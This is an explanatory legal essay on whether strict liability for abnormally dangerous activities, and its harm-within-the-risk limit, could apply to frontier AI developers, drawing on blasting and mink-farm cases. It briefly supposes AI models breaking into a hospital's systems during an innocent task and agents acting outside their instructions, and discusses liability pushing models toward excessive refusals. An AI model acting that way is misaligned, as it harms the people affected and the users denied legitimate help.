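# Which AI Harms Strict Liability Would Cover: The Harm-Within-the-Risk Limit and Frontier AI

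## Strict liability for dangerous activities and the proposal to apply it to AI

American tort law, under which people sue over injuries other than broken contracts, has a special rule called strict liability for a few very dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage its explosions do, however careful it was. If a blast throws a rock through the roof of a nearby house, the company pays for the roof, and the homeowner need not show that anyone made a mistake. But if the company's truck hits a pedestrian while carrying dynamite to the site, and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove that the driver was careless. Strict liability doesn't apply there because dynamite is abnormally dangerous for its explosions, and a truck full of gravel would have caused the same injury.

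The two cases differ because of the harm-within-the-risk limit, under which strict liability covers only the kind of harm whose possibility made the activity abnormally dangerous. Several legal scholars now propose that courts or legislatures treat the training and release of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, much as they treat blasting. An AI company would then have to pay for some injuries without any proof that it was careless. For other injuries, the injured person would have to prove carelessness, as the pedestrian would.

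### Negligence, strict liability, cause and scope

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading text messages is negligent, but a driver who was going slowly and paying attention usually owes nothing. Negligence is the default rule for almost all risky conduct. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it already applies to AI companies.

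Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. In *Sullivan v. Dunham*, a New York case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*, men dynamited a tree on private land, and a falling piece of wood killed a woman travelling on the public highway. The court held the blasters liable even though there was no evidence of negligence or lack of skill.

Under either rule the plaintiff must also show factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a storm had torn off the homeowner's roof the night before the blast, the blast did not cause that loss. Even a harm that the defendant did cause may fall outside the scope of liability, the legal limit on which of the harms they cause defendants must pay for (older texts call it "proximate cause"). *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict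 Liability* (Simons 2009) quotes an example from the Second Restatement, one of the summaries of tort law described below. The keeper of a tame bear is liable to anyone it mauls, whatever precautions the keeper took. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on the highway, and a careful motorist drives into it on a dark night, the keeper is liable only if negligent in letting it escape. Strict liability does not cover the crash because it did not result from the bear's tendency to bite and maul, which is what makes bears dangerous.

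### From *Rylands v. Fletcher* to the Restatements

The modern doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a flooded coal mine. Mill owners had a reservoir built on their land, and the water broke into the shaft of an abandoned mine and ran through connecting passages into a neighbour's mine. The contractors had probably been careless, but the owners knew nothing of the old workings and were not negligent themselves. Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) explains that the neighbour had little basis for a claim under existing law, because the flooding was too indirect to be a trespass and was not continuing or recurring, as a nuisance had to be.

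Justice Blackburn still found for the neighbour in 1866. He wrote that people who bring onto their land something that would probably cause harm if it got out must keep it there "at his peril". If they fail, they must pay for the damage that is "the natural consequence of its escape". The House of Lords affirmed the decision in 1868 but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later English judges took to mean unusual ones. The English rule therefore already contained the two elements of the later American tests, danger and unusualness. It also contained a rough limit on which harms count, since Blackburn tied liability to the escape of the dangerous thing.

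Two American states accepted *Rylands* almost at once, but New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s. By the 1930s, close to half the states had adopted some version of it. In 1938 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, included a similar rule in its first Restatement of Torts. Restatements summarize the common law, and courts often follow them but are not bound by them. The First Restatement called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it was not a matter of common usage and necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate. Its comments treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous in itself, according to a 1978 Alaska opinion on Justia.

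The Second Restatement (1977) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the definition with six factors for a judge to weigh, in its section 520:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
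- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it goes on;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Formally, no single factor is required. Boston read roughly 100 decisions and found that courts relied almost entirely on the third, and that plaintiffs rarely won. Judges tended to conclude, usually without any evidence in the record, that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that negligence law was therefore enough. They also tended to define the activity broadly, which can decide the case before any factor is weighed. For example, no amount of care makes a leaking underground petrol tank safe, but most courts would define the activity as storing petroleum underground, which a careful operator can do safely with sound tanks.

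The Third Restatement replaced the six factors with two requirements. Under its section 20, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not an activity of common usage. A classroom hypothetical on the same page illustrates the first requirement. A farmer burns dry straw off his fields with every reasonable precaution, but about 10 percent of such fires still escape and do substantial damage.

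Simons draws several reasons for the rule from the Third Restatement's comments, and two of them bear on AI. First, courts find it very hard to judge whether someone should have been blasting in a given place at all, so strict liability leaves the blaster to weigh the cost of doing so. Second, the blaster endangers neighbours who pose no comparable risk to the blaster, whereas drivers endanger each other. This is also why the rule doesn't cover common activities.

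The Third Restatement deliberately dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor. This would help a plaintiff suing an AI company, because under section 20 the company could not defend itself by pointing to the diseases its models may help cure, as it could under the Second Restatement. The version that applies depends on the state. Maine's highest court chose the Second in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a blasting case.

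Section 20 covers only physical harm, which means bodily injury and damage to tangible property. It therefore excludes many of the harms AI systems can cause, such as an emptied bank account, a ruined reputation or a manipulated election, however dangerous the system is. Negligence law often doesn't cover these harms either. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer. Under existing negligence doctrine, the consumer would have no claim against the developer.

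There is also an exception, which Simons mentions as a leftover of older law, for people who approach the dangerous activity to get some benefit from it. It might well cover a customer hurt by following a chatbot's bad advice, though it would not cover a bystander hurt by someone else's use of the chatbot.

### Weil's argument

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for extending this category to frontier AI. A developer collects the revenue from a risky model while strangers carry part of the risk, and Weil thinks negligence law only partly corrects this because courts examine carelessness so narrowly. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, he writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether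 the trip was worth the danger to others. A jury in an AI case would likewise hear about the tests and safeguards the developer did or didn't use, but it probably wouldn't consider whether the developer should have trained and released the model at all.

Weil illustrates the gap with a developer that does all the standard safety work on a model, after which someone bypasses the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The example shows well what negligence law misses, but it fits his remedy poorly because scam victims lose money, which section 20 does not cover.

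He then applies the two requirements of section 20. He argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing power. The harder question is whether it creates a highly significant risk despite reasonable care. He expects controversy over this, but he thinks it does, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer can therefore follow every best practice and still leave a serious risk of catastrophe, whether from people who misuse the model or from the model itself.

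Weil acknowledges that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that a mechanical application of existing doctrine would not produce this result. But he objected when a critic wrote that even he thought it very unlikely that frontier AI fits the legal definition. He argues that judges who accept the evidence of extinction-level risk should extend the category to frontier AI because the reasons behind the category apply. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he says he would still prefer a legislature to act first, because companies would then know the rule before the first disaster reached a court.

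*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) also argues for treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) also supports this treatment, starting from the comparison with dynamite.

### The main doubts

Van der Merwe and his co-authors acknowledged in 2024 that frontier AI "could conceivably" qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, but gave two reasons to expect it would not. Courts are slow to add activities to that category, and they typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Ramakrishnan supports the second point with the example of gun sales. Under the Third Restatement, selling a gun is not an abnormally dangerous activity because the danger comes from improper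 use of the gun.

This is a serious obstacle where the harm comes from a user. It looks weaker where a model causes harm from inside the developer's own systems during testing, since the developer hasn't sold anything. It is also unclear how the obstacle applies to a model that customers use over the internet while the developer keeps it on its own servers and can monitor it or cut off access at any time.

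The requirement that an activity be uncommon may be harder to meet than Weil suggests. Shavell (2018) found that American law interprets common activity so broadly that very few activities would clearly count as uncommon. Only a handful of firms train frontier models, but a judge could take an approach like that of the petroleum cases and describe the activity as "developing software" or "providing AI tools", both of which are common. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will spread to more developers, so even training frontier models may eventually stop counting as uncommon.

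Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is about lost benefits. General-purpose models do a lot of good that their developers can't charge for, so a developer that pays for every harm will restrict its models too much. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the company is liable whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far more often than is desirable. Weil answers that government should subsidise the benefits directly and let developers bear the risks. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the company with just as much reason to block that particular answer, and I think he is convincing about the incentive itself.

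The objection is strongest against a rule covering every harm a model causes. If strict liability covered only harm from certain abilities, such as designing a pathogen, a developer would have no new reason to stop its model from answering medical questions. Ramakrishnan finds this narrower rule hard to define. A model that can carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid by itself may be abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear how a court should classify one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He also notes that the narrower rule would cover little, leaving a large number of more ordinary injuries to negligence law.

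### Where the courts stand

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether training or releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The early lawsuits have concerned other questions, mainly whether an AI system is a "product", which would bring in the separate law of defective products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

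Interest in strict liability has grown since then. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, links this to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, but the idea he describes is still a proposal. Some of the same incidents appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The suit is based on a California business statute and seeks a court order rather than damages, so a judge could decide it without ruling on whether strict liability applies to AI. A legislature could also settle that question directly, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

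### What classification would leave open

Whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law for the judge, as Weil explains in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If a judge decided that frontier AI qualified, a developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The plaintiff would still have to show factual cause, and the harm would still have to fall within the scope of liability. Weil's own proposal includes this scope limit, making a developer pay for foreseeable harms that arise from "the inherently dangerous nature of that activity". In *Foster v. Preston Mill*, a blasting case, the limit prevented a mink farmer from recovering under strict liability after the noise of distant blasts caused his animals to kill their young.

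A frontier model can do so many things that people disagree about what the danger is, as they rarely do with dynamite, and different descriptions of the danger lead to different sets of covered harms. Suppose one model helps a user make a pathogen, breaks into a hospital's computers while carrying out an innocent task, and gives a doctor a plausible but wrong diagnosis that kills a patient. If a judge had classified the activity as abnormally dangerous solely because of the pathogen risk, strict liability would not cover the misdiagnosis. The patient's family would have to prove negligence, which would require finding out what a careful developer would have done differently. Ramakrishnan observes that this burden makes a suit more expensive, lowers what a plaintiff can expect in a settlement, and may deter some people from suing.

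## The mink-farm blasting cases

In the spring of 1951 the Preston Mill Company was using explosives to build a logging road in King County, Washington. It blasted in the customary way, twice a day, with charges that usually held no more than 50 pounds of powder and never more than 100. B. W. Foster kept a mink ranch two and a quarter miles away and about 2,500 feet lower. He sued the company and won damages at trial, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed the award in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954) under the harm-within-the-risk limit.

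Mink give birth in May and keep their young, called kittens, with them for about six weeks. During that time the mothers are very excitable. An unfamiliar noise, smoke or a passing dog can set them running back and forth in their cages, and they often kill their kittens. They do get used to continuing disturbances. Traffic on the main highway and railway line near Foster's ranch apparently didn't bother the mink there, but two blasts a day did.

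The witnesses disagreed about how strong the blasts were at the ranch. Foster's manager, Roy Peterson, described "a tremendous vibration" that rattled boxes on the cages and said windows had broken twice. The company's expert had tested charges of the same size with a seismometer, which registered nothing at comparable distances. He thought a 100-pound charge could not break a window that far away, though it would be audible and might shake a lightly supported cage.

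Peterson estimated that the mothers had already killed 35 or 40 kittens when he went to see the company's manager. He didn't ask the company to stop blasting. The manager indicated that the crew would make the blasts as light as possible, and the crew cut the normal charge from 19 or 20 sticks to 14. Officials later testified that a halt of several weeks would have delayed the logging into another season and disrupted the company's mill. Foster sued only for the kittens he lost after Peterson's visit, and the trial judge awarded him $1,953.68. The judge considered the company strictly liable for any further losses of that sort once it knew what its blasting did to the mink.

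### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The Supreme Court reversed the entire award, although it did not dispute that the blasting had led to the deaths. No rock had landed on Foster's property, but that did not matter because Washington already applied strict liability to vibration damage. In an earlier case, *Patrick v. Smith*, contractors had to pay for ruining a neighbour's well with an exceedingly large blast that shook the ground, without any proof of negligence.

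The court relied instead on a phrase in the First Restatement, which confined strict liability to harm resulting "from that which makes the activity ultrahazardous". It held that the risk of noise or vibration causing commercially raised wild animals to kill their young is not one of the things that make blasting ultrahazardous. The opinion does not separate its reasons for this conclusion, although they would decide different cases.

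One reason was the kind of harm. The court said blasting is ultrahazardous because flying debris may hit people or property, or because ground vibrations or air concussions may affect them directly. Vibration reached Foster's cages, but it harmed the kittens only indirectly, by frightening their mothers, and the court found no case that had imposed strict liability for frightening a farm animal.

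The court also reasoned that, even if the danger of blasting included frightening animals, the moderate noise and vibration at that distance were "no more than a usual incident of the ordinary life of the community". The trial judge had found that the blasting did not unreasonably disturb any other nearby landowner. This reasoning depends on distance, so it would not help a company that blasted beside a ranch.

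The court's remaining reason was that the mink's "exceedingly nervous disposition," rather than the normal risks of blasting, caused the loss. It adopted the view in *Liability Without Fault and Proximate Cause* (Harper 1932) that strict liability does not protect a plaintiff against harms that come with the plaintiff's own extraordinary and unusual use of land. Unlike the point about distance, this reason would defeat a mink rancher's claim however close the explosion was.

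The final holding in *Foster* combined these points. It denied strict liability for "harm of the kind here experienced" when it came from relatively minor vibration and noise from distant blasting. *Foster* alone therefore doesn't settle whether the kind of harm would have been enough to defeat the claim. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Gronn et ux v. Rogers Construction, Inc* (1960) suggests that it would. The quarry in that case was only about a third of a mile from the ranch, and the owners said that blasting and machinery had caused stillborn and stunted kittens and left them with adults they could no longer breed. The court still refused strict liability, without relying on distance. It reasoned that the law treats blasting as ultrahazardous because of the physical force of an explosion, not its "psychological" effect on people or animals.

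### The mother mink as a break in the chain

The Utah Supreme Court had reached the same result twelve years before *Foster*, in *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co.* (1942), on facts much more favorable to the mink owner. According to the complaint, an irrigation company repairing its canal set off explosives 100 yards from a mink farm. The noise and vibration terrified the mothers, and 108 of them killed 230 kittens. The owner sued for $5,750, or $25 per kitten. The trial court dismissed the case on the pleadings, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

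The Utah court accepted that if the concussion had killed the kittens directly, most states' law would have made the company liable without negligence. But the mothers had killed them, and the court treated these "independent acts" as breaking the chain of causation, so the owner would have had to allege negligence. The court reasoned that a careful blaster is liable only for the ordinary results of an explosion, such as shock, air vibrations and thrown missiles, which are "physical as distinguished from mental in character". As an example of harm outside that limit, it described a farmer's horse that takes fright at a blast, runs next door and kicks a neighbour's cow.

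Calling the mothers' acts independent is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that all mink behave this way when disturbed with their young. Factual cause was not in doubt either, since the kittens would have lived without the blast. The Utah court distinguished the Squib case, an eighteenth-century English decision that held the original thrower of a lighted firework liable even though bystanders had tossed it away from themselves before it injured someone. The judges reasoned that people can be expected to protect themselves, whereas the mink were showing "a peculiarity of disposition" that nobody would anticipate from an explosion. That is a judgment about which harms belong to the risk of blasting. The *Foster* court was more open about this, quoting the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that such cases ordinarily involve no question of causation and that the limit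 comes from the policy behind the liability.

Justice Wolfe agreed with the result in *Madsen* but gave a more technical explanation. The old common law distinguished trespass, for direct injuries, from "case", for indirect ones. Wolfe thought harm done through an animal's mind was indirect, so the plaintiff had to plead and prove negligence. He left open whether this plaintiff could have done so.

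### Why the warning did not enlarge strict liability

The Washington Supreme Court's reasoning in *Foster* rules out the trial judge's rule, although the court never discussed the warning as a separate issue. Whether a harm falls within the risk that makes blasting ultrahazardous depends on what is dangerous about blasting, and Peterson's visit to the company didn't change that. Strict liability doesn't normally depend on a warning anyway. A blaster whose rock goes through a roof must pay for the roof even if the homeowner never complained. The trial judge's rule still has some appeal, because a company that keeps blasting after hearing about dead kittens seems more responsible for the next litter than for the first.

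A warning changes what a careful person would do next, so it can matter a great deal in a negligence claim, but Foster hadn't claimed negligence. His complaint relied on strict liability and, in the alternative, on nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land. He conceded that the trial judge had in effect decided nuisance against him.

A warning can make otherwise acceptable work negligent, as a decision from the same year shows. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Bell v. Gray-Robinson Construction Co* (1954), the wind was carrying the noise of a power shovel into a mink ranch. The owner explained the danger to the operator, who agreed to try running the machine at half throttle. After watching the mink for ten or fifteen minutes, the owner saw that they were still agitated, though none had died, and asked for a muffler. The operator objected that a muffler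 would damage the machine and worked on for an hour and a half, during which 87 kittens and 15 adult breeders died or became useless for breeding. The next day the crew fitted an improvised muffler and finished the work without disturbing the mink. The court upheld a jury's finding of negligence. It saw nothing wrong with using a power shovel there, but considered it careless to keep running it the same way after the second warning.

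If Foster had sued for negligence, he would have had a weaker case than Bell. His manager never asked the company to stop, and the company did reduce its charges. The only complete remedy anyone mentioned was to stop blasting for several weeks, which would have cost far more than a muffler. A jury might have found the continued blasting careless, but it could easily have decided the company had done enough.

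How easily the defendants could have avoided the harm also mattered in two Canadian cases that the Oregon Supreme Court discussed in *Gronn*. In *MacGibbon v. Robinson*, a landowner who knew about his neighbours' mink blasted two tree stumps during the month when the animals were giving birth. The court held him liable because he could just as well have waited. In *Mason v. Grandel*, an engineer had told a road crew to stop work near a mink farm, but the crew did not stop, and the farmer won a negligence claim.

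The Gronns lost on nuisance as well as strict liability, largely because of what they had requested. Mr. Gronn had asked the contractor to delay one large charge until 1 April, after the breeding season. The foreman said he couldn't postpone it but promised to give notice. The blast came on or after that date, the crew told Gronn beforehand, and he made no further objection. The court thought the contractor was entitled to assume it could safely go ahead.

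The mink owner won a later Utah case, *Summit View, Inc. v. W. W. Clyde & Co* (1965). A highway contractor had parked and run heavy equipment next to the mink sheds, although it could conveniently have put the equipment elsewhere. The contractor had learned on another job about a year earlier how sensitive mink are. The Utah Supreme Court affirmed the damages and cited *Bell*. Its short opinion doesn't mention *Madsen*, and didn't need to, because *Madsen* had only refused to impose liability without negligence.

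### Trespass, low flying and runaway horses

*Foster* acknowledged that owners of frightened animals had recovered damages before, but it explained each recovery on a ground other than strict liability. One of those cases was the Washington Supreme Court's own decision in *Hamilton v. King County* (1938). A landowner had given the county oral permission to dig a drainage ditch across his property, where he and two partners bred mink. They believed the ditch would run more than 150 feet from the pens. The county dug it within five feet of the mink house during the whelping season, and a diesel shovel got stuck for two days within 35 feet of the pens. County workers also used explosives nearby, though the owners had repeatedly warned them about noise. Dozens of females had mated, but only one raised her kittens.

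The court held the county liable because it had exceeded its permission to enter the property. Permission to enter one part of a property does not give a right to enter another part or to ignore the conditions attached to the permission. By exceeding its permission, the county became a trespasser, as the *Foster* court later described it, and a trespasser can be liable for harm that a careful blaster on distant land would not have to pay for. Justice Blake dissented, arguing that anyone who brings wild animals into a thickly populated community should bear the losses that result from the animals' "temperamental instability". The *Foster* court accepted a similar argument about nervous mink sixteen years later.

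In *Maitland v. Twin City Aviation Corp* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1949), the disturbance came from light aircraft practising take-offs and landings. An owner testified that the planes flew over his ranch for about an hour, at heights from 80 feet to 400 or 500 feet, and that he saw mother mink killing their young during the flights. Flying rules set a minimum of 500 feet there. The pilots knew the danger because a map at the airfield showed every mink farm in the area. The court affirmed damages of $3,195.85 and an order keeping the company's aircraft above 500 feet over the ranch from 25 April to 25 June each year. The airport predated the ranch, but the court saw no reason why the owners should have expected unlawful flights.

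*Foster* mentioned a statute that might have given some mink farmers a similar argument. Washington required notice, at certain times of year, before most blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm, but Preston Mill was blasting nearly eight times that far away.

The runaway-horse cases are less helpful than *Foster* suggests. The court cited several in which a blast frightened a horse, the horse injured someone, and the injured person won by proving negligence. One was the Washington Supreme Court's *Klein v. Phelps Lumber Co* (1913). A crew blasting a dam told the caretaker of a duck preserve that a charge had misfired and that he could go on to his house. About half an hour later, the charge went off while he was unloading grain at the barn. His horses bolted, and the wagon knocked him against the barn and ran over his foot. The court upheld a jury's finding that the crew had negligently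 failed to warn him.

But nobody in *Klein* asked for strict liability. The caretaker pleaded trespass, and he apparently conceded that he needed to show negligence if the crew had a right to be there. He also testified that gravel and debris fell on him and the horses, and *Foster* listed flying debris among the dangers that make blasting ultrahazardous. *Klein* therefore shows that he could win by proving negligence, but it doesn't show that strict liability would have failed. *Foster* left that question open too. It assumed for the sake of argument that a violent blast frightening domestic animals might fall within the risk, and held only that harm to mink two and a quarter miles away did not.

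### Two rules in the Second Restatement

In their 1964 draft revision of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's drafters separated two of the ideas that *Foster* had combined. Section 519(2) limited strict liability to the kind of harm whose risk makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 524A barred a plaintiff from recovering for harm that resulted from the abnormal sensitivity of the plaintiff's own activity. *Torts -- Proximate Cause in Strict-Liability Cases* (Gillam, 1972) reports that the drafters endorsed the mink cases in their note on section 519. Neither section included a separate rule for *Foster*'s point about faint, distant vibration.

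The two sections can lead to different results. Suppose a blast shakes the ground and ruins an experiment that ordinary traffic would also have ruined if it had passed any closer. Damage from ground vibration is the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous, so section 519(2) would allow the claim, but section 524A would probably defeat it because the experiment was unusually sensitive. Conversely, section 519(2) rules out strict liability for the pedestrian hit by the dynamite truck, even though the pedestrian was not unusually sensitive. The mink farmers' claims faced problems under both sections.

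Gillam thought the courts had drawn the limit too narrowly in the mink cases. He argued that the limit is meant to exclude accidents that could have happened just as easily during a harmless activity, such as a leak of stored flammable liquid that only turns a neighbour's grass brown. In his view, the blasting itself killed the mink, and the blaster could insure against that loss or pass it on to customers as easily as the loss of a house. He conceded in a footnote that the mink's abnormal sensitivity might justify the result.

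But his test may help the blasters more than he supposed. Bell lost mink because of noise from a power shovel, and Maitland because of noise from aircraft, with no explosives involved in either case. Mother mink kill their young at almost any strange noise, so the deaths don't seem to result from anything special about dynamite. Gillam could fairly answer that a power shovel two miles away would not have disturbed Foster's ranch.

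Gillam preferred the approach of an Indiana appeals court in *Galbreath v. Engineering Construction Corp.* (1971). Dynamite had broken a gas pipe, and a nearby backhoe engine ignited the escaping gas, burning a man repairing the pipe. The trial court had rejected strict liability because neither vibration nor debris had hurt him. The appeals court reversed, holding that strict liability should cover any reasonably foreseeable result of the blasting.

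Foster might have done better under that test, since Preston Mill knew about the deaths while it was still blasting. But Gillam cites the view that strict liability depends on whether the defendant could foresee the risk when it began the activity. Peterson complained only after the blasting was under way, which might have been too late. Foster would then have had to show that a company starting a road could have foreseen the effect on mink more than two miles away.

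The Washington Supreme Court, which had decided *Foster*, later applied strict liability in favor of unusually sensitive plaintiffs in *Langan v. Valicopters, Inc.* (1977). A helicopter spraying pesticide on one farm had contaminated the crops of the Langans, organic farmers next door. The residue measured 1.4 parts per million, below the federal limit of 2.0 for tomatoes and beans, but the Langans' organic growers' association withdrew their certification, and they pulled up the plants. A jury awarded them $5,500.

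The court upheld strict liability. It quoted section 519(2), and the harm fitted that rule well enough, since aerial spraying is dangerous mainly because pesticide can drift onto a neighbour's crops. The sprayers could have argued that only an unusually sensitive kind of farming would lose its market over a residue within the legal limit. But the court treated the organic farm as a reason why spraying beside it was inappropriate, and it did not mention *Foster* or section 524A. A Washington mink rancher could now cite *Langan* to argue that an unusual use of land does not by itself rule out strict liability. The rancher would still have to persuade a court that frightening animals is part of what makes explosives abnormally dangerous.

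## How courts decide whether a harm is within the risk

Courts usually start with the text of a Restatement when deciding whether a harm falls within an activity's risk, and the three Restatements word the limit differently. Section 519 of the First Restatement, as Boston reproduces it, covered harm resulting "from that which makes the activity ultrahazardous". It also limited recovery to plaintiffs whose person or property the defendant "should recognize as likely to be harmed" if the activity went wrong despite every precaution.

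The Second Restatement dropped that restriction and gave the limit its own subsection. Under section 519(2), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, strict liability extends only to "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". Because the section refers to the possibility of harm, an unlikely harm can still be a reason for strict liability. Blasting, for example, is abnormally dangerous partly because a blast might throw rocks through a roof, even though most don't.

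The Third Restatement limits liability for abnormally dangerous activities through a general rule, section 29, which confines liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The comments apply this rule to strict liability as well as negligence, so it covers even a blaster who was careful. The relevant risks for a careless driver are the ones that made the driving careless, while for a blaster they are the ones that led the law to impose strict liability on blasting. Section 23, on abnormally dangerous animals, includes the same limit in its own wording. In the text from Lewis & Clark Law School, the owner is strictly liable "if the harm ensues from that dangerous tendency".

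### The comparison in four steps

Courts rarely set out their reasoning in stages, but it usually amounts to this:

1. Name the features that made the activity abnormally dangerous.
2. List the harms that those features threaten.
3. Describe what happened to the plaintiff.
4. Compare what happened with the list, by kind of harm, by the manner in which it came about and by class of victim.

At the first step, a judge has to identify what stays dangerous about the particular activity, such as blasting with dynamite, hauling it or storing it, even when everyone is careful. Naming the dynamite is not enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), also in Open Casebook, a tank car leaked about a quarter of its 20,000 gallons of a flammable, toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He wrote that abnormal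 danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities", and pointed out that natural gas is also flammable and poisonous, yet operating a gas well is not ultrahazardous.

The kind of harm matters most at the fourth step, and it is the only comparison that section 519(2) mentions. Courts have disagreed about how much the way the harm happens should matter. New York used to require owners to prove negligence if a blast damaged their property without throwing anything onto it. The state's highest court abandoned that rule in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), after contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage and, according to the owner, wrecked it. The court reasoned that its oldest cases had rested on the likelihood that an explosion in a built-up area would do damage, so it did not matter whether rocks or a shock wave caused the damage.

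A strict liability claim can fail because of who was harmed, even when the harm is of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Cave Quarries, Inc. v. Warex LLC* (Justice Molter, 2024), a quarry hired a company to blast a rock wall about 25 feet from the quarry's own asphalt plant. A hidden seam of mud let some of the explosives slip out of position and go off in mid-air, and the blast crushed the plant. Such damage is a typical danger of blasting, but the Indiana Supreme Court held that the quarry had to prove negligence. It reasoned that strict liability for blasting protects neighbours and bystanders, who don't benefit from the work and have no chance to bargain over who bears the loss. If the same explosion had flattened a building next door, the blasting company and the quarry would both have been strictly liable to its owner.

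By contrast, strict liability usually still applies when the harm is more extensive than expected. If a blaster expects at worst a cracked window and the shock brings down the whole wall, the blaster pays for the wall. A comment to the First Restatement, which Molter quotes, classed blasting as ultrahazardous because "it is impossible to predict with certainty the extent or severity of its consequences". Damage far worse than anyone predicted is therefore part of the risk that justifies strict liability for blasting.

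Negligence law has long treated the extent of harm similarly. In *Polemis*, an English case excerpted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, the defendants' lawyer conceded that a careless person cannot escape liability because the damage was greater than expected. He argued only that the type of damage was unforeseeable, and the court rejected that argument. The main exception in strict liability is for plaintiffs whose own activity is abnormally sensitive, like the mink ranchers under section 524A.

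### The dynamite truck and the gasoline tanker

In an example that Gillam traces to a comment in the draft Second Restatement, a truck carrying dynamite to a blasting site hits a pedestrian. Hauling dynamite is abnormally dangerous because no amount of care can make it reasonably certain that the load won't explode, according to a First Restatement comment in the Alaska opinion on Justia. The threatened harms are therefore those that explosions cause, such as burns, wounds from flying metal and collapsed walls. The pedestrian's crushed leg might be medically identical to an explosion injury, so "kind of harm" can't just mean the medical result. The strict liability claim fails because the dynamite played no part in crushing the leg.

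If the collision sets off the load, the result changes. An ordinary traffic accident was the trigger, but the explosion is what people feared from the truck, and its victims recover without proving that the driver was careless. (This assumes a company hauling its own explosives. Section 521 of the Second Restatement exempts some common carriers, which are firms that transport goods for the public, and a trucking company relied on it in a 1978 Missouri case on Justia.)

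Suppose the truck catches fire, a police officer shouts that it is carrying dynamite, and someone breaks an ankle running away, but the load never explodes. A court that counted only the physical effects of explosions would refuse strict liability, much as the Oregon court did when blasting frightened mink. But people run from burning dynamite because it may explode, and they would not have fled a burning load of bricks in the same way. A court could reasonably count injuries from the escape among the harms that make dynamite dangerous to have nearby.

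The gasoline tanker example comes from *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). In 1967, a trailer tank overturned and spilled thousands of gallons of gasoline onto a road in Olympia, Washington. Carol House, who was seventeen, was driving home when she drove into the gasoline and died in the fire. Justice Hale wrote that the real causes of the accident would remain something of a mystery. The Washington Supreme Court held that strict liability applied to hauling gasoline in bulk by road. House's death matches the risk of that activity in every respect. Gasoline in that quantity spreads and ignites, the fire it threatens is what killed her, and other motorists are the people most exposed to it.

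Three variations show where the steps become harder to apply. If the tanker's brakes fail and it hits a bus without leaking, the passengers have to prove negligence, as they would if it had been carrying milk. If the gasoline spills but doesn't ignite, and a motorcyclist skids on it, the answer is probably the same, since spilled milk is slippery too. But if the gasoline seeps into a farmer's well, the result depends on which dangers the court named at the second step, so a judge's explanation of why an activity is dangerous may unintentionally decide later cases. The farmer must prove negligence if the court classified the activity as abnormally dangerous solely because of fire, but not if it also mentioned poisoning.

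### When something unexpected sets off the danger

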